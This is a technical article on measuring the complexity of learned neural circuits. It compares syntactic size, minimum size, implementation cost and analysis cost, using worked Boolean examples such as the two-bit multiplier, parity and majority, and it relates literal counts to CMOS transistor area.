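# Measuring the complexity of learned neural circuits: written size and implementation cost

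## What does it mean to measure the size of a learned circuit?

A circuit is a set of simple operations wired together so that the results of some feed into others. Engineers design circuits for computer chips, but training can also produce them. Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until the network performs some task, and researchers can sometimes write down the resulting computation as a circuit. The *learned circuit* is that computation, regardless of the notation used to describe it. The same computation can be written in many notations, some much longer than others, so the measured size of a learned circuit depends on the notation and on what is counted. Chip designers have faced this problem for decades. Researchers who study the insides of language models encountered it more recently, and they count different things.

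### Boolean functions and how to write them

A Boolean function takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 (false or true) and returns 0 or 1. A truth table defines the function by listing its output for every combination of inputs, so a function of n inputs has a table of 2ⁿ rows. One example is the function f of four inputs a, b, c and d that returns 1 when at least one of a and b is 1 and at least one of c and d is 1. Its table has 16 rows, and f is 1 in 3 × 3 = 9 of them, because three of the four settings of a and b meet the first condition and three of the four settings of c and d meet the second.

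Logic designers write OR as addition and AND as multiplication. A *literal* is one occurrence of a variable or its negation in an expression. The crudest way to turn the table into an expression is to write, for each row where f is 1, an AND of all four inputs (negating those that are 0 in that row), and then to OR the nine products together. The result has 36 literals, most of them redundant. A much shorter expression does the same job with eight:

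f = ac + ad + bc + bd

Both are *sums of products* (SOP), that is, ORs of ANDs of literals; logicians call this disjunctive normal form. Deleting any literal or any whole product from the eight-literal version changes the function, so trimming will not shorten it further. Factoring will, just as in school algebra:

f = (a + b)(c + d)

This is a *factored form*, an expression that can nest ANDs and ORs to any depth. It has four literals, which is the minimum because f depends on all four inputs.

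Gates are the hardware counterpart of these operators. With two-input gates, the sum of products for f needs four ANDs and three ORs, seven gates in all. The factored form needs two ORs and one AND, and three gates is the fewest possible because f depends on four inputs. *The Unit Gap* (Krinkin, 2026) restates the classical argument that a function that depends on k inputs needs at least k − 1 two-input gates, since each gate merges two signals into one.

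In a circuit, the output of one gate can feed several others, which designers call *sharing*. In an expression, the repeated part has to be written out each time. Sharing doesn't reduce the number of gates needed for f alone, but suppose the same circuit must also compute (a + b)e. Built separately, f takes three gates and (a + b)e takes two, for a total of five. If both use the same gate for a + b, the total falls to four.

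Sharing can also save gates in a circuit with a single output. The parity of three inputs is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Computing it with two-input ANDs and ORs and free negation takes six gates with sharing and nine without. The main theorem of *The Unit Gap* was that sharing never saves more than one gate in such circuits, but Krinkin withdrew the paper when Luiz Antonio Busnello produced parity as a counterexample. For larger functions, the differences in size between forms can be exponential.

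Programs for *logic synthesis*, which turn a Boolean description into an optimised network of gates for a given technology, often work on an *and-inverter graph* (AIG). Every node of this graph is a two-input AND gate, and negation is a mark on a wire, so it adds no node. *DAG-aware Synthesis Orchestration* (2023) describes how to build an AIG by factoring the sums of products and then replacing each OR by De Morgan's rule, under which "x or y" becomes "not (not x and not y)". Applied to f, this method gives three AND gates. Without factoring first, the same rule gives seven. Both graphs correctly represent f. *Inverter Redistribution through Self-Dual and Self-Anti-Dual Function Transformation* (2026) notes that AIGs differ in this respect from canonical forms, which fix one representation for each function. The number of nodes in an AIG therefore describes only the graph found so far, and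 a smaller graph for the same function may exist.

### Two kinds of learned circuit

In some research, the learned circuit is Boolean logic in exactly this sense, and training can produce it directly. The most common method goes back to *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). Each neuron computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of two inputs. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) sorts these into four ANDs, four ORs, two exclusive-ors (XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ), two constants, and four pass-throughs that forward one input or its negation. A choice among 16 functions has no gradient for training to follow, so the method lets signals take any value between 0 and 1, replaces "x and y" with the product xy, and gives each neuron a weighted mixture of all 16 functions. After training, each neuron keeps only the function with the largest weight, which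 leaves a circuit of ordinary gates.

Other researchers start from a neural network and extract logic from it. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes the easy case, a network with binary inputs whose neurons output 1 when a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Every neuron then computes a Boolean function, so the whole network is a Boolean circuit. Two such neurons can compute f. The first outputs 1 when at least one of a and b is 1. The second outputs 1 when twice the first neuron's output plus c plus d is at least 3. A single neuron cannot compute f. The weights on a and c would have to sum to at least the threshold, as would the weights on b and d, so all four would sum to at least twice the threshold. But the weights on a and b would have to sum to less than the threshold, as would the weights on c and d, so the same four would also sum to less than twice the threshold,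 which is a contradiction.

Extraction can also work on networks whose internal signals are not binary. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports an experiment with networks trained on random formulas made of two-variable ANDs. The extraction algorithm uses only the absolute values of the first-layer weights, and pairs each input with the one whose column of weights correlates most closely with its own. When the network had been trained on enough examples to generalise fairly well, these pairs sufficed to reconstruct the formula.

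The most ambitious attempt so far is *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). They replaced every block of two small language models, DistilGPT2 and BERT-base, with minimised truth tables and simple counting circuits, then tested the results on sorting tweets by emotion. The better version of the DistilGPT2 circuit labelled 66.5% of test tweets correctly, compared with 74.7% for the original network and 64.0% for a classifier based only on which word pieces occur. The circuit is therefore a fairly loose approximation of the network, and its size is not the size of a circuit equivalent to DistilGPT2.

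The procedure of Li and colleagues also treats truth-table rows that never occur in the data as free, so the minimiser can assign them either output. For example, if a and b were never both 0 in the data, f would shrink to c + d, a single gate. The size of an extracted circuit depends on which inputs the researcher considered and how much error they accepted.

Researchers who study language models usually use "circuit" in a different sense, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. The nodes may be components, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform it at each position. They may also be features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a concept. The edges represent the flow of information between nodes.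 Some researchers look for a small set of components that is enough to produce a behaviour across a whole dataset, while others trace how features combine to produce the answer to a single prompt. In either case, the circuit should be *faithful*, meaning that it reproduces the model's behaviour when the experimenter ablates or alters the rest of the model.

Boolean circuits and language-model circuits are both drawn as nodes and arrows. But an AND gate has no inner workings to explain, whereas a single node in a language-model circuit may be an MLP with millions of weights. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) states that its reported size counts edges and leaves out the computation inside the components. Although a diagram of the three gates for f fully specifies f, a diagram of three attention heads doesn't show what each head does.

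### Four meanings of "complexity"

People who call a learned circuit complex may mean any of four quantities. The easiest to measure is *syntactic size*, the number of symbols, gates, nodes or edges in one written form. Its weakness is that it can change when the function doesn't, as with f above, which can be written with eight literals or four.

*Minimum size* is the smallest syntactic size among all equivalent forms of a given kind, so it does not depend on how a circuit happens to be written. It is much harder to obtain than syntactic size because someone has to rule out every smaller form. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) found the minimum for a circuit that multiplies two two-bit numbers. They trained a network of threshold neurons on the complete multiplication table and extracted a circuit with nine nodes. They then used a SAT solver, a program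 that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution, to look for circuits with zero gates, one gate, two gates and so on. The solver showed that no circuit with seven or fewer gates exists, and it found one with eight. Training had come within one gate of the minimum, although the procedure included nothing to make the circuit small. The result is encouraging, but the problem has only four input bits, and exact search of this kind quickly becomes infeasible as functions grow.

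In research on language models, "minimal" usually has a narrower meaning, because researchers search only the subgraphs of one fixed network and do not consider different computations with the same behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes grades of minimality within that search. A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness. In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks faithfulness, though removing several at once may not. No faithful circuit is smaller than a cardinally minimal one. When Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each of 19 small circuits, 11 were cardinally minimal and the others contained edges that could be removed without breaking faithfulness.

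*Implementation cost* is what it takes to run the computation on a stated device, measured in transistors, chip area, delay, or the small lookup tables that serve as logic on an FPGA (a chip that users can rewire after manufacture). *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) states that a smaller Boolean circuit generally takes fewer resources to run. That is surely right as a generalisation, but the paper still reports separately the number of neurons, the number of operations left after simple pruning, and the circuit size and running time after synthesis for a particular FPGA. One reason not to infer implementation cost from size alone is that delay also depends on depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The factored circuit for f has depth two. The seven-gate circuit has depth three if its ORs form a balanced tree and depth four if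 they form a chain, with the same number of gates either way.

*Analysis cost* is the work that a person or an algorithm must do to answer a stated question about the circuit. If the question is how many input settings make f equal to 1, the factored form gives the answer directly as three times three. Counting from the sum of products is harder, because each product holds in four rows and these sets of rows overlap. If the question is which inputs are jointly enough to make f equal to 1, the sum of products lists the answers (a with c, a with d, b with c, b with d), while the factored form, though shorter, needs further work.

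Some researchers choose a form to suit the question they want to answer. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) aims for forms that make such questions tractable. It shows a single neuron both as a circuit and as an *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD), a graph that evaluates a function by testing its variables in a fixed order. Whoever writes the diagram also chooses the order, which can change its size. The diagram for f has four test nodes in the order a, b, c, d and six in the order a, c, b, d.

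### Why interpretability researchers want a size measure

Interpretability researchers, who try to understand what goes on inside trained networks, are mainly interested in analysis cost, but they usually report syntactic size.

One use is to compare explanations and choose between them. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, borrow the principle of minimum description length, which measures an explanation by the number of bits needed to communicate what it explains:

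L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

The first term on the right is the length of the explanation, their measure of complexity. The second measures unfaithfulness as the length of the corrections needed to recover the true behaviour. For example, "f is c + d" is shorter than the correct explanation of f, but it is wrong in three of the 16 rows, and the corrections would have to identify those three. Both terms are necessary because an empty explanation would minimize the first and a complete copy of the model would minimize the second. Gauderis and colleagues propose fixing the tolerable error first and then choosing the most concise explanation that stays within it.

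Size also determines which checks a researcher can feasibly run. Senthil Kumar points out that a circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs of edges, so a computer can test them all. A circuit with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, which is too many to test. At least for questions that require a search through subsets, syntactic size directly determines how much computation the analysis takes.

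A more ambitious use of circuit size is to judge whether people can understand a model at all, or whether one training method makes models easier to understand than another. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) measures "reverse-engineering complexity" by the size of the smallest faithful circuit for a behaviour, and uses this measure to study the effect of training models on adversarial inputs, which are altered to provoke mistakes. The paper distinguishes this measure from the simplicity of a model's internal representations, because a model can have simple representations without having a simple causal structure.

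A more direct test of understanding, suggested by Barez and colleagues, is whether people who have seen an explanation predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better than people who have not. They also note that human studies are usually expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but not to experts in other fields. Counting edges is easy and gives everyone the same number. These are good reasons to use edge count as a proxy, but they don't show that people find the smaller circuit easier to understand.

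### Size relative to a library

Every count depends on a *gate library*, the set of operations that each count as one unit. With two-input ANDs and ORs, f has size three. Its and-inverter graph also has size three, but only because negations aren't counted; if each NOT counted as a unit, the same graph would have size nine. With threshold neurons, f has size two. With four-input lookup tables, f has size one, as does every other function of four inputs, including those with far longer expressions.

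The certified minimum for the multiplier likewise depends on which gates are allowed. The library that Elser and Lal gave the solver contains two-input ANDs and ORs, with negation allowed on any input, but no XOR. Two gates in the solver's eight-gate circuit only compute an XOR of two earlier signals. If XOR were added to the library, one gate could replace both. Seven gates would then suffice, and the learned circuit would be at least two units above the minimum, even though the multiplication table and the trained network would be unchanged.

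For language models, the corresponding choice is which components to use as units, such as whole layers, attention heads or individual features. Researchers have no agreed way to convert between these units. Gauderis and colleagues observe that the complexity of an explanation also depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computational capabilities. Units that are familiar to one person may need a page of definitions for another. A claim that one learned circuit is smaller than another therefore requires measuring both in the same units, and if the claim is about ease of understanding, the intended reader must already understand those units.

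## How far apart can the sizes of one function be?

The function f from the previous section takes eight literals as a sum of products, twice as many as the four it takes in factored form. With 20 inputs, this ratio can exceed 500, and for some families of functions it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Comparing two forms is fair only if each is about as short as its kind allows, which depends on the methods used to shorten them.

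### Minimising a sum of products

Two-bit multiplication is a convenient example because it is small enough to work through by hand and because Elser and Lal trained a network on it. The factors are A = 2a₁ + a₀ and B = 2b₁ + b₀. Their product lies between 0 and 9 and fills four output bits, p₃p₂p₁p₀. The bit p₁ is the hardest to write down. It is 1 when the product is 2, 3 or 6, which happens in six of the 16 rows of the truth table. With the inputs in the order a₁a₀b₁b₀, those rows are 0110 (1 × 2), 0111 (1 × 3), 1001 (2 × 1), 1101 (3 × 1), 1011 (2 × 3) and 1110 (3 × 2).

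An *implicant* of a function is a product of literals that equals 1 only in rows where the function is 1. It is a *prime implicant* if deleting any of its literals would make it equal 1 in a row where the function is 0. A shortest sum of products needs only prime implicants, because any other implicant contains a literal that can be deleted. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, from the 1950s, therefore first finds all the prime implicants and then chooses which ones to use.

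The first stage merges rows that differ in a single bit and drops the variable in which they differ. An apostrophe marks negation, so a′ is 1 when a is 0. For p₁ the merges are:

- 0110 and 0111 give 011–, which is a₁′a₀b₁
- 0110 and 1110 give –110, which is a₀b₁b₀′
- 1001 and 1101 give 1–01, which is a₁b₁′b₀
- 1001 and 1011 give 10–1, which is a₁a₀′b₀

The algorithm then tries to merge these products, which requires dashes in the same position. No two of them meet this requirement, so the list of prime implicants is complete.

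In the second stage the algorithm looks for the cheapest selection that covers all six rows. Row 0111 lies in a₁′a₀b₁ and in no other prime implicant, so that product has to stay. Rows 1110, 1101 and 1011 force the other three in the same way. The minimum is therefore

p₁ = a₁′a₀b₁ + a₀b₁b₀′ + a₁b₁′b₀ + a₁a₀′b₀

with 12 literals, half of the 24 that the six complete rows would take.

The second stage often involves a choice. For example, the function of three inputs that is 1 unless all three are equal has six prime implicants (ab′, a′b, bc′, b′c, ac′ and a′c). Each covers two rows, and each row where the function is 1 is covered by two of them, so no implicant is forced. Three are enough, for example ab′ + bc′ + a′c. But someone who begins with ab′ and a′b needs two more products, say b′c and bc′, and ends up with four. Removing any of these four would leave a row uncovered.

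Quine–McCluskey avoids this problem by searching for the best cover, but the computation required can grow exponentially. Espresso, a program from the early 1980s that became the standard heuristic, enlarges products, drops the redundant ones, and then shrinks some of the rest so that it can enlarge them in another direction. It does this without listing all the prime implicants. In the four-product cover, row 101 lies in both ab′ and b′c, so ab′ can shrink to ab′c′ and grow again into ac′. This makes bc′ redundant and leaves three products. Such moves usually end at or near the minimum, but they do not prove that no shorter cover exists.

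According to Wolfram Science's *[Boolean] formula sizes*, no function of n inputs needs more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ products. Few functions come close to that limit. Of the 65,536 functions of four inputs, 28,904 need four products, which is the most common number, and only 26 need all eight.

### Dividing out common factors

Factoring starts from a sum of products and pulls out the parts that its products have in common. *Multi-level Minimization* (2003), a set of lecture slides on logic synthesis, treats this as division. The aim is to write an expression F as GH + R, where G and H have no variables in common and R is a remainder. The method handles a variable and its negation as unrelated symbols, so it amounts to ordinary school algebra. The slides give this example, which has 24 literals:

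F = ae + af + ag + bce + bcf + bcg + bde + bdf + bdg

Dividing F by e means collecting the products that contain e and deleting e from each, which gives a + bc + bd. Dividing by f or g gives the same result. So F = (a + bc + bd)(e + f + g) with no remainder, and this form has only eight literals.

A formula predicts the saving. Multiplying out GH repeats H once for every product in G, and G once for every product in H. If |G| is the number of products in G and lits(G) the number of its literals, factoring saves

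(|G| − 1) · lits(H) + (|H| − 1) · lits(G)

literals. For F that is 2 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 16. Dividing the first bracket by b saves one more, and the final form (a + b(c + d))(e + f + g) has seven literals. It can't be shorter, because F depends on seven inputs.

The same steps work on the multiplier. Dividing p₁ by a₁b₀ gives the quotient a₀′ + b₁′ and leaves two products over. Dividing those by a₀b₁ gives a₁′ + b₀′. The result has eight literals:

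p₁ = a₁b₀(a₀′ + b₁′) + a₀b₁(a₁′ + b₀′)

The other outputs are easier. The product is odd only when both factors are odd, so p₀ = a₀b₀. The top bit p₃ is 1 only for 3 × 3, so it is the AND of all four inputs. The bit p₂ is 1 for products of 4 and 6, which gives a₁b₁a₀′ + a₁b₁b₀′, or a₁b₁(a₀′ + b₀′) after factoring. If negation is free, an expression with L literals takes L − 1 two-input gates. The last column of the table lists these gate counts.

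| Output | Literals as SOP | Literals when factored | Two-input gates for the factored form |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| p₁ | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| p₂ | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| p₃ | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 18 | 14 |

No set of separate factored forms has fewer than 18 literals. The expressions for p₀, p₂ and p₃ contain each of their inputs once. Every input must appear at least twice in p₁, because raising it from 0 to 1 turns p₁ on in some rows and off in others. If an input appeared only without negation, raising it could never turn the output off, and if it appeared only with negation, raising it could never turn the output on.

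A function can have several shortest factored forms, though. Here is another for p₁:

p₁ = (a₁b₀ + a₀b₁)(a₁′ + a₀′ + b₁′ + b₀′)

It also has eight literals. Algebraic division would never produce it, because the two brackets share variables and multiplying them out relies on the rule that a₁a₁′ is 0. Although the two forms have the same number of literals, they need different numbers of gates once the four outputs can share gates.

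### The multiplier with shared gates

A circuit for the whole multiplier can begin with the four ANDs a₀b₀, a₁b₁, a₁b₀ and a₀b₁. The first of these is p₀. A fifth gate ANDs a₀b₀ with a₁b₁ to give p₃, and a sixth ANDs a₁b₁ with the negation of a₀b₀ to give p₂. These six gates compute every output except p₁.

The algebraic factored form of p₁ then needs three more gates, for a total of nine. Its brackets are the negations of a₀b₁ and a₁b₀, which the circuit already has, so two ANDs and an OR complete it. The other form needs only two more gates, for a total of eight. Its second bracket is the negation of p₃, by De Morgan's rule, so it takes an OR of a₁b₀ and a₀b₁ followed by an AND with "not p₃". If the library includes XOR, p₁ needs only one more gate, the XOR of a₁b₀ and a₀b₁, for a total of seven.

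The network that Elser and Lal trained learned a nine-gate circuit. The network had three layers of four threshold neurons, and the training constraints drove each neuron either to copy one signal or to weigh three signals equally. Equal weighting computes the majority of the three, which becomes an AND or an OR of two signals when the third is held constant. After training, three neurons were copies, eight were ANDs and one was an OR, with three negations in the wiring. The nine-gate circuit above has exactly the same counts when laid out in three layers of four. The eight-gate circuit would also have fitted in these layers, with four copies instead of three, so the architecture did not rule it out.

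To prove that eight gates is the minimum, Elser and Lal wrote a logical formula for each possible number of gates. Its variables specify each gate's type and two sources, and the value of every signal in all 16 rows. Any gate could feed any later one, and all four outputs could share gates. For eight gates, the formula had 680 variables and 9,716 clauses, and the solver returned the circuit described above. There is no such proof for the seven-gate circuit. The search excluded XOR, so six gates might be enough when XOR is allowed.

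Minimum circuit sizes have been proven only for small functions. *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (2021) credits Knuth with finding the exact circuit size of every function of four and five inputs, and reports that doing so for even one function of six inputs is computationally difficult. For larger multipliers, engineers compare the best circuits they know. Most of these consist of half adders, which add two bits, and full adders, which add three. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (2025) shows that such designs are often larger than necessary when every two-input gate is allowed, and reduces the size of circuits for multiplying two n-bit numbers by about 10%. Since multiplication circuits could still shrink by this much after decades of study, the best-known size of a less familiar function may be well above its minimum.

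### What a negation does to the count

In the multiplier, factoring removes a quarter of the literals. *Deep learning for logic synthesis*, a project description from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, gives a four-input function with a similar saving, from seven literals to five. For other functions, the sum of products can be larger than the factored form by a much wider margin.

The function f = (a + b)(c + d) is the smallest interesting member of a family that *Multi-level Minimization* calls the Achilles' heel function:

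(x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) ⋯ (xₙ₋₁ + xₙ)

In this form it has n literals. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of products. Each product contains one variable from each of the n/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n/2) products with n/2 literals each. None is redundant, because setting the variables in one product to 1 and the rest to 0 makes only that product equal 1. The minimum sum of products therefore has (n/2) · 2^(n/2) literals. For n = 4 this gives the eight literals of f. For n = 20 it gives 10,240, compared with 20 in factored form.

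The size explodes because a sum of products has to list every combination that meets all ten conditions. It cannot nest, so we cannot write the conditions separately and require them all.

Now negate the function. By De Morgan's rule the result is

x₁′x₂′ + x₃′x₄′ + ⋯ + xₙ₋₁′xₙ′

which is a sum of products with n literals. So at n = 20 one function needs 10,240 literals and its negation needs 20, although anyone who has a circuit for either can get the other by adding one NOT gate. If negation is free, the circuit size does not change at all. The factored size does not change either, since De Morgan's rule turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND while keeping the number of literals the same.

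Designers use this to shorten expressions. In the slides' example, ad + ae + bd + be + cd + ce has 12 literals, while its negation, a′b′c′ + d′e′, has five. Negating that expression gives (a + b + c)(d + e), a factored form of the original function that also has five literals.

Someone who extracts a two-class classifier from a trained network has to decide which class the output 1 stands for. This labelling has nothing to do with how the network works, but it can change the size of the sum of products exponentially. Anyone who reports such a size should at least compute it for both labellings.

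### Parity

Choosing between the two labellings does not always reduce the size. The negation of parity is parity with one input negated, so both have the same size in every form that allows negated inputs.

Parity on eight inputs equals 1 on 128 of the 256 rows of its truth table. Changing any single input changes the output, so no two of those 128 rows differ in just one bit, and the first stage of Quine–McCluskey cannot merge any of them. Each row remains a product of eight literals, which makes 1,024 literals in total. The 128 products are the maximum for eight inputs, since the limit for n inputs is 2ⁿ⁻¹.

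Nesting makes the expression for parity much shorter. The parity of two signals P and Q is PQ′ + P′Q. If P and Q are themselves the parities of two halves of the inputs, the expression contains the parity of each half twice, once as it is and once negated. Doubling the number of inputs therefore multiplies the number of literals by four, from 1 for one input to 4 for two, 16 for four and 64 for eight. This gives n² literals for n inputs when n is a power of two.

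Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that no formula does better, and Rossman (2019), in *Gate elimination and formula lower bounds*, gives a short version of the argument. Let A be a set of rows where the function is 0 and B a set of rows where it is 1. Let N be the number of pairs, one row from A and one from B, that differ in a single input. Then every formula for the function has at least

N² / (|A| · |B|)

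literals. For a formula that consists of one literal, this is easy to see. A row of A can then have only one partner in B, the row with that variable flipped, so the ratio is at most 1. When an AND or an OR joins two formulas, their literals add up, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ensures that the ratio for the whole is no greater than the sum of the ratios for the parts. In the case of parity, A and B can each contain half of the 2ⁿ rows. Every row in A has n neighbours and all of them are in B, so N is n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ and the bound is n².

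The n² bound does not apply to circuits, because a circuit can compute P and Q once and reuse the results. Each XOR then needs only the two ANDs and one OR in PQ′ + P′Q. Combining n inputs takes n − 1 XORs, or 3(n − 1) gates. This gives 21 gates for eight inputs, and the six gates for three-input parity in the previous section.

Schnorr proved in 1974 that this is also the minimum for ANDs and ORs with free negation. The proof, as Rossman presents it, shows that fixing one well-chosen input always removes at least three gates:

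1. Take a gate g at the bottom of the circuit. In a smallest circuit it reads two different inputs, x and y.
2. The input x must also feed a second gate h. Otherwise, fixing y at the value that decides g's output would cut x off from the circuit, and parity depends on every input.
3. The gate h cannot be the output of the circuit. If it were, some value of x would fix the output, and no single input can do that to parity.
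4. So h feeds a third gate. Setting x to the value that makes h constant eliminates g, h and that third gate.

The remaining circuit computes the parity of n − 1 inputs, or its negation. One input requires no gates, so each additional input requires at least three more. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) restates the proof as a numbered hierarchy of small steps so that a computer could check it more easily.

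Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025) proved in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* that, when negation is free, every smallest AND/OR circuit for parity is a tree of n − 1 blocks, each of which computes a two-input XOR or its negation. The circuit therefore contains XOR blocks even if the library has no XOR gate. If the library does have one, each block counts as one gate and the total falls to n − 1.

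| Form of n-input parity | Size | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of products | n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ literals | 1,024 | 524,288 |
| Formula of ANDs and ORs | n² literals (n a power of two) | 64 | 256 |
| Circuit of ANDs and ORs | 3(n − 1) gates | 21 | 45 |
| Circuit with XOR gates | n − 1 gates | 7 | 15 |

The step from the third row to the fourth is as large as possible. Three AND and OR gates can replace any XOR gate, so adding XOR to the library never shrinks a circuit by more than a factor of three.

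Carmosino and colleagues list several functions with proven lower bounds on the size of AND/OR circuits, and parity is the only one whose exact minimum size is known. The minimum for the sum of n bits modulo 4, for example, is known only to be between about 4n and 5n gates.

Most Boolean functions do not have exponential gaps between the sizes of their forms. Shannon showed in 1949, by counting circuits, that almost every function of n inputs needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, even with sharing. Rossman states the bound as more than 2ⁿ/n. A sum of products never needs more than n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ literals, so its size for a typical function is less than n²/2 times the number of gates in the best circuit. The ratio can grow exponentially only for functions whose circuits are unusually small. A trained network of modest size computes such a function, so this result does not rule out exponential gaps for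 learned circuits.

### Majority and threshold neurons

The majority function of 11 inputs is 1 when at least six of them are 1. Six inputs equal to 1 guarantee an output of 1 and five do not, so each of the 462 sets of six inputs gives a prime implicant. The minimum sum of products needs all 462, because when exactly six inputs are 1, only the prime implicant for those six equals 1. It therefore has 462 × 6 = 2,772 literals. The negation needs just as many, since it is 1 when at least six inputs are 0.

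A single threshold neuron does the same job. It gives all 11 inputs a weight of 1 and fires when the sum reaches 6.

Majority is harder than that to build from ANDs and ORs, though far easier than the sum of products suggests. Khrapchenko's bound shows that a formula needs at least 36 literals. (Here A is the set of rows with five 1s, and B is the set with six. Each set has 462 rows, and each row in A differs from six rows in B by a single input.) With sharing, a circuit can count the 1s. A full adder takes seven ANDs and ORs, and a three-input majority takes four, as in ab + c(a + b). Six full adders and two three-input majorities can decide whether the count reaches 6, using 50 gates in total. A smaller circuit may exist, but this one uses 50 gates to compute what the neuron computes with a size of one.

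Elser and Lal's training method has a setting that limits how many equally weighted inputs a neuron can rely on, and therefore how much logic it can contain. With a limit of three, the multiplier took the nine gates and three copies described above. With a limit of five, training found a multiplier with only nine neurons in two layers. Three of them computed five-input majorities, five computed three-input majorities and one was a copy. Elser and Lal call this circuit smaller but caution that the wider gates may make it more complex. They explain that a tight limit moves complexity out of the neurons and into the wiring between them.

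They also found two different circuits for one function in a network they trained on Rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next value is x XOR (y OR z), where y is the cell itself and x and z are its left and right neighbours. They traced two output cells back through the weights. For one cell, the network computed y OR z and then built the XOR from two ANDs and an OR. For the other, it took the majority of three signals: the negation of the majority of x, y and z; the AND of NOT x and y; and the OR of x and z. Each circuit has four gates, ignoring a neuron that only copies x. The first has three layers of gates and the second has two. But two of the second circuit's gates are three-input majorities, each of which takes four ANDs and ORs to build, so in an AND/OR library the second circuit needs ten gates and the first still needs four. If the library includes XOR, two gates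 are enough for Rule 30.

XOR gates can save at most a factor of three, but no constant factor limits the saving from threshold neurons. The amount of logic inside a neuron grows with its number of inputs, and unequal weights can add more. Elser and Lal mention a nine-input neuron with weights in the proportions 29, 25, 19, 15, 12, 8, 8, 3 and 3. It counts as one neuron, the same as a two-input AND.

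## Which size measure best predicts hardware cost?

A nine-input threshold neuron needs far more transistors than a two-input AND, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to hardware cost. Of the measures in the previous section, the number of literals in factored form is probably the best predictor of area on an ordinary chip. There is a physical reason for literal count to track area, and in tests it does only somewhat better than the number of nodes in an and-inverter graph. This advantage does not hold for FPGAs.

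### Two transistors per literal

Most digital chips use static CMOS, which builds each gate from two networks of transistors. The pull-down network sets the output to 0 by connecting it to ground, and the pull-up network sets it to 1 by connecting it to the power supply. Each transistor is a switch controlled by one input. Switches in the pull-down network close when their input is 1, and those in the pull-up network close when their input is 0. Two switches in series conduct only if both are closed, like an AND, and two in parallel conduct if either is closed, like an OR.

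One example is the AND-OR-invert gate, which computes the negation of ab + cd. Its pull-down network has a and b in series, in parallel with c and d in series. It conducts exactly when ab + cd is 1, which makes the output 0. The pull-up network has to conduct in all other cases, so it has a and b in parallel, in series with c and d in parallel. Each of the four literals takes one transistor in each network, for a total of eight. Computing the same function with two separate AND gates and a NOR gate would take 16.

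The running example f = (a + b)(c + d) likewise takes eight transistors to produce its negation and two more for an inverter that turns the negation into f. A single gate that followed the sum of products ac + ad + bc + bd would need 16 transistors and the inverter. The University of Washington course notes *Multi-Level Logic Optimization* give the rule as two transistors per literal.

Inverters are one reason the rule is only approximate. Another is that long chains of transistors in series are slow, so designers limit their length and split large expressions across several gates. The output of one gate then becomes an input of the next and counts as a literal there. For example, three two-input NOR gates can compute f with six literals and 12 transistors.

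Tempia Calvino, Mishchenko and colleagues, in *Improving Standard-Cell Design Flow using Factored Form Optimization*, presented in 2023, extend the count to and-inverter graphs with shared nodes. A node that feeds only one place can stay inside a larger expression. A node that feeds several places has to be a signal of its own, and each use of it is a literal. With O outputs and G two-input nodes, of which M feed only one place, the graph has

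O + 2G − M

literals. The first two terms count every place that uses a signal, and the last removes the uses that stay inside an expression. For f this gives 1 + 6 − 3 = 4, as it should.

The formula shows a smaller saving from sharing in the two-bit multiplier than the gate counts did. Four separate factored forms take 14 gates and 18 literals. The nine-gate circuit with sharing has 17 literals, so it saves five gates but only one literal. The eight-gate circuit has 15 literals. Sharing a two-input gate between two places saves a gate but no literals, because two copies contain four literals and one shared gate also accounts for four: two of its own and one at each place that uses it. The shared signal also needs a pair of transistors at each of those places.

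### Tests against chip area

*Experiments in Logic Optimization* (1988), a Bell Labs study, tested literal counts on 93 public and industrial designs, using two synthesis systems, MIS and BOLD, to gather over 5,000 data points. The researchers concluded that literal counts gave a good estimate of area before routing, the step that adds the wires. They limited this conclusion to their own library of standard cells (ready-made layouts for small gates) and their own technology mapper, the program that covers a network with them. They also found that stronger optimisation improved results by 10% to 30% but took at least twice the computation, and that quick methods could predict the results of slower ones.

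In *DAG-Aware AIG Rewriting* (2006), Mishchenko, Chatterjee and Brayton took the opposite view. They argued that mappers often use cost functions that do not correlate with literal counts, and that the nodes and levels of an and-inverter graph correspond better because mappers start from such graphs or similar ones. On a standard set of benchmarks, their node-based program ABC reduced standard-cell area by 13% compared with no optimisation, while the literal-based programs MVSIS and SIS reduced it by 9% and 6%. But these programs differed in much more than the quantity they minimised. ABC made ten fast passes over each circuit with its own transformations, so its better results may be due to the algorithm and not the measure.

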